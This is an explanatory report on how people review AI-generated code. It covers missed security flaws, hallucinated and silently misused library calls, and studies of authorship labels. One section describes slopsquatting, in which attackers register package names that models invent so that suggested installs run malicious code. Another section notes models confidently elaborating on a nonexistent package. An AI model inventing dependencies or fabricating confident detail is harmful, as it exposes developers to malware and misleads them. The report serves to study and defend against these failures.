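In a later experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants to review a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. Some participants received no further instructions. The researchers told others that they were interested in security, and gave some of these a checklist as well.

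The program wrote a user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Neither of these planted flaws was a missing check.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
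| The same, with 22 checklist questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 relevant checklist questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Instructing reviewers to look for security flaws raised their success rate from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, counting both flaws together. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers with the instruction as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this refers to the odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

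The checklists made no significant difference beyond that. Even when all seven questions were relevant to the change, more than half of the reviewers missed the logged password. A checklist can remind reviewers to look for sensitive information in error messages, but they still have to notice that this query contains a password.

The only uninstructed reviewer who found the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this problem. The most common explanation from uninstructed reviewers who missed it was that they had been concentrating on something other than security. One reviewer said they had been looking at the code's structure and readability and would probably have missed the flaw anyway.

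Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, so those who finished were probably more motivated than average, which makes the 3% figure more striking. But the result applies to flaws in lines that the reviewers could see. A general instruction to think about security may help less with omissions, since a warning in the 2021 experiment did little to help people find the unchecked number. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two studies differed in many other ways.

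### Security checks missing from code written with Copilot

Both Braz experiments used human-written code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional developers who each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI tool. The researchers recruited the developers through a freelancing website, paid them 100 Australian dollars and gave them two hours for both tasks. They told the developers in advance that they would assess the code for security as well as functionality.

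One task was to open a secure connection to a server. When a program does this, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that identifies it. The program has to check that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, and that the name on the certificate belongs to the server it wanted. The following Java code leaves out the second check:

```java
SSLSocket socket =
    (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket(host, 443);
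socket.startHandshake();
return socket;
```

In Java, a connection of this type doesn't compare the names unless the programmer turns that check on. Without the check, the code still connects to every genuine server, so it passes any test that uses one. It will also connect to an attacker's server that presents a valid certificate for a different site. To catch this, a tester has to set up a server with the wrong name on its certificate and confirm that the program refuses to connect.

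The other task was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. Copilot helped developers write working code, especially on this more complex task. It slightly reduced some insecure patterns but didn't significantly improve security overall or enable developers to write fully secure code.

Only two of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts, even though they knew the researchers would assess it. Many wrongly thought their finished code was secure. The fact that the code worked probably contributed to this belief, because a successful connection looks the same when the check is missing.

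Mousavi and colleagues later tried prompts that specifically asked for security, which fixed some but not all of the problems. The version of Copilot in the study ran on GPT-4o, and a current model might include more of the necessary checks without being asked. The developers were also writing code under time pressure, not reviewing a finished change, and they didn't need security experience to take part.

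The profile-editing flaw that only one of Bappy and colleagues' 14 developers noticed was also a missing check.

### A dropped annotation in the Linux kernel

A model can also leave something out when it rewrites existing code. This happened in a patch that kernel developer Sasha Levin submitted to the Linux kernel, which was included in version 6.15. In a reader discussion on the news site LWN, *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?* (lucaswerkmeister, 2025) quotes the site's report that a model had written the entire patch, including the description of the change.

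The patch replaced one implementation of a hash table, a structure for looking up data quickly, with another that the kernel already provided. The new version takes the size as an exponent of two, so the model correctly changed 128 to 7 (2⁷ = 128). The model also removed an operation that was no longer needed. LWN reported that Levin, who presented the patch at a conference in June 2025, described the code as correct and efficient.

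But the model had also dropped `__read_mostly`, an annotation that groups a variable in memory with others that the kernel reads often and seldom changes. This grouping can make a program faster but doesn't affect its results, so ordinary tests couldn't have revealed that the annotation was missing.

Two people who knew the code well overlooked the change. The maintainer who accepted the patch, writing as nevets (2025), said he thought Levin had written it himself and wouldn't have removed the annotation without mentioning it. Levin, writing as sashal (2025) in the same discussion, said he had missed it too. He said he had felt comfortable submitting the patch because he wrote the kernel's hash table file. That knowledge would have helped him check the new code, but it didn't make him notice that the annotation was gone.

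The omission probably did no harm. nevets thought the annotation could likely be removed, since the data was used only to display diagnostic information and speed didn't matter there, but that the removal should have been a separate patch. sashal agreed that it was an issue but considered it minor. Still, the reviewer accepted a change he hadn't noticed, and only afterwards worked out that it was probably safe.

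## When does an invented or misused library call escape review?

A library is a collection of ready-made code, and its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it offers and the rules for calling them. A model can invent a function, parameter or package, which is called a hallucinated API, or it can call a real function incorrectly. An invented function causes an error once the program reaches it, so it mostly goes unnoticed in lines that nobody has run. A misused real function may cause no error, so reviewers can miss it even after reading and running the code. Coding agents that run their own code can correct many of the mistakes that produce error messages, but they can't rule out this kind of misuse just because the code ran successfully.

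### Why an invented name looks right

Pandas, a Python library for tabular data, has functions called `to_csv`, `to_json`, `to_excel` and `to_html`. A model that has learned this pattern can easily write `to_yaml` for YAML, another common file format, but pandas has no such function. Even a reviewer who knows pandas may miss the error, because the name follows the library's convention.

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that imported `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's Python library. The library contains nothing of that name, but OpenAI once published a separate toolkit called Gym, so both halves of the name are familiar.

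Other wrong names were correct in an earlier version of the library. The same researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, for a program that answers questions about a PDF using LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The program imported the PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, but LangChain had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. Three of the import lines were out of date in this way. A reviewer who had learned the older version would remember them as correct.

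A model may also surround an invented name with convincing detail. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asks for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. The false name came from the user, but 16 of the 17 models in the study accepted it. Another model attributed an invented package to Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to check that it exists.

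### Loud errors that arrive late

In a compiled language such as Java or Rust, the compiler normally looks up every function before it produces a program, so an invented one stops the build wherever it is. Python looks up a function only when it runs the line:

```python
def export(table, path):
    if path.endswith(".yaml"):
        table.to_yaml(path)
    else:
        table.to_csv(path)
```

Every test with a CSV file passes, but the program crashes the first time somebody asks for YAML. If the library call is inside a block that swallows exceptions, the program doesn't crash, and the user just gets no file.

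Many code editors underline names they can't find. In the survey that Gao and colleagues summarise, respondents said that such editors made bugs easier to identify. Some added that giving the model more information often led it to correct invented objects. These are impressions rather than measured detection rates.

### Silent misuse of real functions

A call can use a real function with legal values and still do the wrong thing. The arguments may be in the wrong order:

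```python
re.sub("colour", "color", text, re.IGNORECASE)
```

A call to `re.sub` that searches for "colour" and passes `re.IGNORECASE` as the fourth argument replaces at most two lower-case occurrences, though it looks as if it replaces every occurrence, in capitals or not. The fourth argument is the maximum number of replacements, and Python stores `re.IGNORECASE` as the number 2. Two replacements are enough for many short texts. Python has deprecated this form since version 3.13 but still runs it.

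The unit may be wrong:

```python
requests.get(url, timeout=5000)
```

Many libraries measure timeouts in milliseconds, but `requests` uses seconds. A call with `timeout=5000`, meant to wait five seconds, works normally until a server stops responding, and then the program can wait 83 minutes.

A default setting may not suit the data:

```python
customers = pandas.read_csv("customers.csv")
```

When pandas reads a file, it treats the text "NA" as a missing value by default. If a customer file has a column of two-letter country codes, pandas drops the country for every customer in Namibia, whose code is "NA". A reviewer sees nothing to question in the line that reads the file, because the setting that causes the error doesn't appear in it.

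The behaviour may also depend on the library's version:

```python
digits = customers["phone"].str.replace(r"[^0-9]", "")
```

In older versions of pandas, `df["phone"].str.replace("[^0-9]", "")` removed every character that wasn't a digit. Since version 2.0, the same call has looked for the literal text `[^0-9]`, which no phone number contains, so it changes nothing. A model trained mostly on older code could easily write this call, and a test with a number that is already all digits would pass.

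Finally, some functions accept any named argument and ignore the ones they don't recognise. Python normally stops with an error if a call names an unknown argument, but `**options` in this definition turns that check off:

```python
def fetch(url, **options):
    retries = options.get("retries", 0)
    ...

fetch(address, max_retries=5)
```

The function doesn't find `retries`, so it makes no second attempt, but the call still works whenever the first attempt succeeds. Many JavaScript functions ignore options they don't support. The standard `fetch`, for example, has no `timeout` option, so it ignores one that the caller passes. When a model invents part of an API in this way, the mistake produces no error message.

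Static analysis is of limited use here too because, as *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) points out, it can check only whether a call is legal. For example, it can't determine whether a timeout of 5,000 seconds is a mistake, because that value is legal and might be intentional.

### How often models get calls wrong

For their October 2026 study, Majdoub and colleagues had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write 100 Python programs with LangChain and similar libraries for AI agents. They checked the import lines by hand and found at least one problem in 84 of the programs:

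| Problem | Errors | Programs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Real component, wrong location | 93 | 81 |
| Missing import | 79 | 54 |
| Invented import | 28 | 25 |
| Outdated import | 17 | 17 |
| Unused import | 11 | 9 |

Most of these errors are easy to notice, and an unused import does little harm. The researchers chose libraries that change unusually fast, so the 84% figure doesn't apply to Python code in general. Most of the errors involved components that exist, and only 28 of the 228 involved invented ones.

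Strong models invent packages much less often. A package is the downloadable form of a library, usually hosted on a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The rates were 4.4% to 6.0% for Python and 1.7% to 2.9% for JavaScript.

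Small models invent packages far more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models were invented. One of the eight, with about 1.5 billion parameters, invented nearly half of the packages it named.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers count. The 24.7% would have been 32.3% if the study had treated Python's built-in modules as invented packages. Churilov's own rates fell by about a fifth between versions of the paper, mainly because earlier versions had counted some correct import lines as errors. (A Python program imports `yaml`, for example, from a package called PyYAML.)

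The same problem makes a high figure for Rust hard to interpret. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested six models, including GPT-5, and classified 22% of their references to crates (Rust's packages) as invented. The most frequent "invented" crate was `thread`, which is part of Rust's standard library. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models confuse parts of the library with separate packages. But their rule labels any name that isn't on a list of crates as invented, so it might also flag a correct program that imports `thread` from the standard library and then calls `thread::spawn`. Such false positives could also explain why a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had almost the same rate as one with 32 billion.

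Models make more mistakes with less common libraries, though the clearest evidence comes from older models. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that only 39% of GPT-4o's calls to rarely used cloud-computing functions were valid. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small models and found that they invented 13% of their calls to public libraries and 85% of their calls to a Huawei project's private functions, which they couldn't have seen in training. A current agent can usually search the project's files, so it shouldn't have to guess as often.

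All of these studies count calls that don't exist or don't load. Silent misuse is harder to count because someone has to decide what the code should have done. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) counted silent misuse of Java's security functions in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*. They gave two models 12 kinds of task, such as encrypting data or opening a secure connection, and kept only programs that compiled and used the right API. They searched these programs for 13 known mistakes, including predictable encryption keys and hard-coded passwords.

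At least one such mistake appeared in 36.6% of the programs written by GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, and in 58.5% of those by Llama 3.3, an older open model. An earlier study found mistakes in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs on the same tasks. The improvement is substantial, but more than a third of GPT-5.5's working programs still had a security fault that neither the compiler nor an ordinary run would reveal. Lu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's step-by-step reasoning, so its usual performance may be better.

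### When an outsider registers the invented name

Installing a package that doesn't exist normally fails with an error. But anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If an attacker has published a package under the invented name, the installation succeeds with no change to the generated code, and the attacker's code can run on the programmer's computer. People call this attack slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

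The attack is practical only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested this in *We Have a Package for You!*, as part of the first large study of the problem. They used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and collected the packages that each sample needed, partly by asking the model to list them. The commercial models invented 5.2% of their packages and the open ones 21.7%. Together they invented 205,474 different names.

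The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases, and in none of them in 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model common questions, note the names that recur and register them. However, 81% of the names came from only one of the 16 models.

Churilov repeated the study on the five newer models, using the same questions. The rates resemble those of the best models from 2024, but the comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from the answers and didn't ask the models for lists. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these names could target users of several companies' models at once, although the registries block some of the names.

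Churilov's list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which made it possible to see whether attackers would use it. Only one of the names was registered in that time, and that package was empty. About 1% of more than 2,000 other invented names were also registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

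People install packages with names that models invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`. The name belonged to a real command, but no such package existed. Lanyado published a harmless one, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these downloads may have come from software that copies or scans new packages, so the number of people fooled is unknown.

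A reviewer can't detect the attack by checking that the package exists, because the attacker may have already registered the name. Spracklen and colleagues make the same point about automatic checks. Rust programmers have some protection, since mentioning a crate in the code doesn't download it unless somebody has added it to the project's list of dependencies.

### What running the code and reading the documentation change

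A coding agent that runs a program sees the error message from any invented function the program reaches and can try again. *StateMirror* (2026) suggests that such feedback works well. It describes software that checks an agent's tool calls, such as requests to open a file, before they run. Telling the agent what was wrong corrected 95% of the invalid calls. These calls were to the agent's own tools, not to libraries, but an agent could use a clear library error message in much the same way.

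Majdoub and colleagues built a system that finds current library documentation, has a model write the program, checks that the program compiles and that its packages load, and sends any problems back to the model. Across 300 tasks, this reduced library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and by 55% for Mistral. Many errors remained, perhaps because the system compiles the program without running its logic, which in Python leaves most function names unchecked. The study also counts any program that compiles as correct, so it doesn't measure silent misuse.

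When a package is missing, the system checks that PyPI has one of that name and installs it automatically. This is another weakness, because a slopsquatter may have registered a malicious package under a name the model invented.

Documentation helps only if the model follows it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older or smaller models on 270 library functions that had changed after the models' training. The models often ignored a short description of the change. Even when they tried to use the new version, only 43% of their examples ran. Full documentation raised this to 66%, and wrong parameters were among the most common remaining faults. Irrelevant documentation can do harm. In Jain and colleagues' study, a poor search tool reduced the share of valid calls to common functions by as much as 39 percentage points.

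For silent misuse, documentation may matter more than running the code. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 relevant passages from security guides, documentation and code examples, the share of working programs with a mistake fell by 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on the search method. The share fell to zero when they gave the model descriptions of specific mistakes to avoid. But those descriptions covered the same 13 mistakes that the researchers were looking for, so the model had in effect been told what the test would check.

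No study here measures how many invented calls remain in the finished work of a current agent that has full access to documentation and can run code. Churilov excluded agents because they could eliminate the errors by looking things up. Few invented calls probably remain in lines that the agent has run.

### Do people notice the silent cases?

Experiments that measure how often people notice a wrong argument order, unit or default in generated code are hard to find. Lu and colleagues measured how often misuse occurs, but not how often a reviewer would accept it. They identified misuse with a security tool and a manual check by one of the researchers, who knew which 13 mistakes to look for.

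The closest evidence comes from the security experiments described earlier. In the 2022 study by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers without special instructions missed the program's use of MD5, a notorious choice that many programmers recognise by name. Reviewers may well miss an error like `timeout=5000` more often, because nothing about it would alert someone who doesn't know which unit the library uses. McAleese and colleagues listed unfamiliarity with particular libraries among the reasons their paid reviewers missed planted bugs, even though those reviewers could consult reference manuals and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer.

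## Does knowing that a model wrote the code change how people read it?

A provenance label tells the reader whether a model or a person wrote a piece of code. Labels affect how people read code. In a 2026 eye-tracking experiment, reviewers looked longer at code labelled as generated. There is much less evidence that labels help reviewers find more errors. In a small study, mostly of students, people who knew that GitHub Copilot had written the code fixed more of its bugs. In a much larger experiment, the label had no clear effect on whether people accepted wrong code.

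Knowing that a model wrote the code could make people check it less, because of automation bias, or more, because many developers say they distrust generated code. Researchers test this by showing people identical code and varying only the stated author.

### What an eye tracker measures

An eye tracker, often attached below the screen, records many times a second where a person is looking. Software then matches each position to the code displayed there.

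When people read, their eyes stop briefly, then jump to another spot. Researchers call the stops fixations and the jumps saccades, and they usually count a stop as a fixation once it lasts about 200 milliseconds. The total fixation time on a function shows how long a person looked at it. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest scanning or skipping.

Neither measure shows whether the person noticed an error. Someone may stare at a wrong line because they have spotted the mistake, because the line confuses them or because their mind has wandered.

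### Longer looks at labelled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files each. The participants had worked in the industry for an average of seven years. The files were about 77 lines long, and participants had up to ten minutes for each, with no tests to run.

People had written all of the code. The researchers took it from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021, and presented parts of it as the work of a model. They told participants to imagine a company that let its staff use a chatbot called CodeForgeAI as long as they labelled the code it wrote. The researchers invented the chatbot so that people's opinions of a real product wouldn't affect the results.

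Each participant saw labels in two of the four files. Each label was a comment with the tool's name, the date and time, and the prompt, and the editor highlighted the code it applied to. Seven segments, from 2 to 25 lines long, were labeled for some participants but not others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

Participants fixated on a segment for an estimated 39% longer when it carried the label, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. The original estimate was 0.33 on a natural-log scale, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56.

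The label's effect depended on the code. It was negligible for segments that people read quickly. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) to an average of 15 seconds on a six-line segment with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line segment. The estimates for single segments are uncertain because people varied a lot in how long they looked at the code.

Saccade length hardly changed. The estimated effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, or from 7% shorter to 11% longer. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly.

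That conclusion relies heavily on saccade length. If one reviewer reads a function line by line once and another reads it that way twice, the second is more thorough, but their average saccade length is about the same. The extra time could therefore reflect a second careful pass or just slower reading.

It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from believing that a model wrote the code. The label highlighted the segment and gave readers a prompt to compare it with, and either might have drawn attention even if the label had named a human author.

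The study's biggest limitation is that it can't show whether the extra time helped. The researchers planted faults in every file, such as wrong variables and function calls, to make the reviews realistic. But they didn't score whether participants found the faults, and they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. Participants wrote comments and decided whether to approve each file, so a later analysis could in principle count the faults they caught.

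Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues, in which longer fixation on buggy code correlated with finding more bugs. This is only weak evidence that looking longer helps.

### How reviewers used the label

In interviews after the reviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. One engineer had soon decided that it was all code and needed careful review.

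The other 12 changed their criteria according to how much they trusted models. Those with more trust expected few logical errors, so they looked instead at readability, coding conventions and consistency with the rest of the file. Those with less trust concentrated on the logic. Subtle errors are usually logical errors in tidy code, so knowing that a model wrote the code could direct a reviewer's attention towards or away from them, depending on the reviewer's trust in models.

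The label also affected how people interpreted strange code. A game developer said that oddly complex code written by a person probably had a reason behind it, but that the same oddity in an AI-written function would immediately stand out. A label may help here by removing the benefit of the doubt that reviewers give colleagues.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, looking back and forth between the two. Seven treated it as documentation, usually reading it before the code. Two did both.

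In one file, for example, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the function said it converted to Fahrenheit. Someone checking the code against the prompt could easily spot the mismatch. Using the prompt as documentation seems riskier, because a reader who already knows what a function is supposed to do may assume the code does it. Neither approach would reveal a mistake in the prompt.

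### What reviewers say and where they look

Many participants said they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer, but their eyes didn't make shorter jumps. Others said the label hadn't changed their approach, but they still tended to give the prompt or the labelled code some extra attention.

One test manager said they trusted a model's logic more than a person's and gave labelled code little attention unless they had time to spare. Yet they spent longer on the two labelled files than on the two unlabelled ones. The files differed in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but the group as a whole also spent longer on identical segments when they were labelled.

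Reviewers can also be unaware of what they look at. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Ford and colleagues of how programmers read proposed changes. Every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

A change in where people look doesn't necessarily affect what they find. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2024, in which 37 students each reviewed six patches to a Java charting library. Labels described the author as a senior or junior developer and the patch as high or low priority. About 60% of the students said the author's experience didn't influence their decision to accept a patch, but they looked more at the relevant functions when the author was labelled "senior".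 Their reviews were correct 68% of the time for "senior" patches and 65% for "junior" ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The priority label had an effect similar to the one Khojah and colleagues found. Students spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority patches and 406 on low-priority ones. Their accuracy was 70% and 63%, respectively, but that difference could also be due to chance. The extra time may have improved accuracy, but the study was too small to tell.

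This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys of how people review generated code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, says that its comparisons show differences in reported judgments, not the effect of authorship on actual reviewing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) acknowledges that its questionnaire may have influenced how respondents thought about the subject by mentioning "low-effort AI-generated contributions" and stricter review criteria.

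### Machine labels before language models

Researchers were testing how authorship labels affect the way people read code before language models wrote much of it. Two experiments from 2020 used patches attributed to automatic repair tools, programs that try to fix bugs without human help.

Huang and colleagues gave 37 students code changes to review and told them that a man, a woman or a machine had written each one. They tracked the students' eyes and recorded their brain activity with a medical scanner. Students accepted changes less often when told that a machine had written them, though *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes the effect as small. According to Butler and colleagues, the students also acknowledged a bias against machines roughly three times as large as their gender bias.

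Lower acceptance doesn't show that the label improved detection, because general suspicion would also have led students to reject more correct changes.

Bertram and colleagues showed reviewers patches that all came from repair tools but labelled some as human-written. Reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written, as Khojah and colleagues recount. The average saccade length, about 100 pixels, didn't differ significantly between the labels. According to Yabesi and colleagues, reviewers also preferred the readability and style of the patches labelled as human-written.

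Shifting attention from the code to the tests could help readers who study the tests closely enough to realise that an important case is missing. It could also do harm, because readers who only confirm that the tests pass will accept a subtle error that the tests don't catch.

### Repairing Copilot's errors

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured whether knowing the code's origin helped people fix it. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. The bugs were Copilot's own errors, although the researchers had chosen prompts that would produce them.

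The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. Everyone had 20 minutes per project and could run the code and ask Copilot for help. Eleven of the 14 people in the uninformed group said afterwards that they hadn't realised a model had written the code.

This happened even though some of the errors looked strange. One piece of code gave a lion feathers, and another only returned the answers to the example inputs. If people don't notice that a model wrote code like this, they are even less likely to notice it with plausible code from a current model.

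| Average | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Fixation time per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Time reading the instructions | 49 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Searches and jumps through the code | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 |

Of the 12 bugs, informed participants repaired about seven on average and uninformed participants about five. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported putting in more effort.

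This is the best evidence that a label can help people deal with errors, but it has several weaknesses. With only 14 people in each group, a few unusually good programmers could have produced much of the difference. If the label had no effect, the chance of a difference at least this large would have been about 4%. The researchers also compared many other measures, and the differences in searching and in Copilot use were statistically weaker.

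The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more, so part of its advantage may have come from Copilot's help rather than closer reading. Everyone knew they had to check and repair the code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a label would stop a busy reviewer from approving a wrong program that nobody had questioned.

Tang and colleagues suggest that informed participants did better partly because they paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code, but their figures don't clearly support this. They report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments in the informed group, which would mean that group spent relatively less time on the prompts. They may have inverted the ratio by mistake.

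### Accepting wrong code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), by Singh and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether a label reduces false acceptances. In this experiment, 385 people reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, a small edit suggested in response to a reviewer's comment. Some revisions were correct and others were wrong, and each was labeled as written by a person or by AI.

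The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but code complexity did. People accepted wrong revisions more often in more complex code. The researchers found no good evidence that this effect depended on the label.

This doesn't rule out a useful effect. Only people who saw a wrong revision could falsely accept one. If about half of the participants did, split evenly between the two labels, each group had about 96 people. With acceptance rates near 50%, chance alone would often produce differences of up to 14 percentage points between groups of that size. A benefit as large as the 13 points in Tang and colleagues' experiment could therefore have gone undetected.

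Butler and colleagues ran an even larger experiment, with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The description of each change ended with a sentence saying either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used. Across 1,788 reviews, this sentence had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, ratings of its author or the number of comments. This experiment didn't measure detection of the bugs either.

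The researchers didn't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. The number of comments is a poor substitute, because a comment may be about a variable's name, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

The engineers may also have overlooked the sentence about AI. Some clearly read it, because 28 of 238 written responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the other code. But the researchers didn't check whether each person had noticed it. Engineers did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was labelled as junior. A label could evidently affect the ratings, although the author's job title was more prominent on the page than the sentence about AI.

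Butler and colleagues think the AI label had no effect because almost all of these engineers used AI themselves (only 2% said they never used it to generate code). The researchers cite a study at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. This explanation is plausible, though it concerns how people judge the author. An engineer can think no less of a colleague for using AI and still check that colleague's code more carefully.

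No study here convincingly shows that labeling code as model-written is enough by itself to make reviewers find more errors. A convincing test would track reviewers' eye movements, as Khojah and colleagues did, and also count the planted errors reviewers caught and the false alarms they raised. It would need several hundred participants.

### Labels in everyday projects

Labels can direct attention only if some code is unlabelled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on Tang and colleagues' result to argue for labels, but warns that reviewers may stop noticing them in a project where nearly every change has one. This effect is argued rather than measured, but it fits how quickly people learn to ignore routine warnings.

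Labelling whole changes is also imprecise. In a single change, a person may write the structure, have a model generate a function and tests, and later make repairs by hand. Khojah and colleagues labelled individual segments, but many coding agents now just add a line to the change's description naming the agent as a co-author, so a reviewer can't tell from the label which parts the model wrote.

Labeling code as model-written may be most useful for correcting a false assumption about the author, such as the maintainer's belief that Levin had written the Linux kernel patch himself. But people who know that a model wrote the code can still miss an error, as Levin did with the dropped annotation.

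## Is generated code harder to review than human code?

Many developers say that generated code is harder to review than human code, and there are plausible reasons to believe them, but experiments that give people both kinds of code and count the errors they miss are hard to find. Most comparisons use GitHub data to measure how often projects accept each kind of change, how much discussion it attracts or how often it needs fixing later. In one comparison, changes written by AI agents needed fixing more often than human changes. In another, they introduced bugs about as often or less often. Neither shows whether reviewers are worse at finding errors in generated code or just receive more errors to find.

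### What reviewers miss in human code

Reviewers miss many errors in human code too. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, nearly half of the participants missed a corner-case bug in human-written code. So a study in which people miss half of the errors in generated programs doesn't by itself show that generated code is harder to review.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,063 human-written pull requests (proposed changes) that popular GitHub projects had merged (accepted) in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 2.34% of them had needed a later change to fix a mistake. The true share merged with errors is probably higher, because this figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed, that took longer to fix or that somebody fixed in a different file.

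Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that, besides finding errors, code review spreads knowledge, trains newcomers and keeps a team aware of what is changing. A count of review comments is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer found. The paper also cites earlier research in which the size of a change and how widely it was spread across files affected how well reviewers found defects.

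Generated code could be harder to review when there is more of it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares changes to the files that set up servers and networks. The median human pull request had 71 lines, while the median for one group of agent-written ones had 302. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on 71 lines reads about 210 lines an hour. At that pace, 302 lines would take about 85 minutes. To finish them in 20 minutes, the reviewer would have to read about 900 lines an hour.

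### Why generated code might be harder

A reviewer who doesn't understand a colleague's line can ask why it is there. If the online shop's page-count function rounds down, the colleague may explain that another function adds the last page, or may realise that they forgot it. The reviewer can also ask a coding agent, but its answer may be a plausible reason made up afterwards. The person who gave the agent the task may never have thought about rounding. The reviewer then has to work out what the code should do before checking that it does so.

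Agents can also write long changes quickly, but their changes aren't always longer than human ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 agent-written pull requests with 6,135 human ones and found that the agents' were smaller. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found that changes from Claude Code and Devin tended to be longer than human ones, while those from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex tended to be shorter.

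Finally, models may make mistakes that reviewers don't expect from people, such as sorting a list of options when nobody asked for it. A reviewer who has spent years finding colleagues' mistakes may not think to look for extra steps.

### Why it might be no harder

A consistent style can help reviewers find errors, and if generated code has fewer typos and other trivial mistakes, reviewers also have more time to check the logic. But a careless slip can be a useful sign that the author was in a hurry and that the rest of the code needs a closer look, and reviewers don't get that sign when the code is clean.

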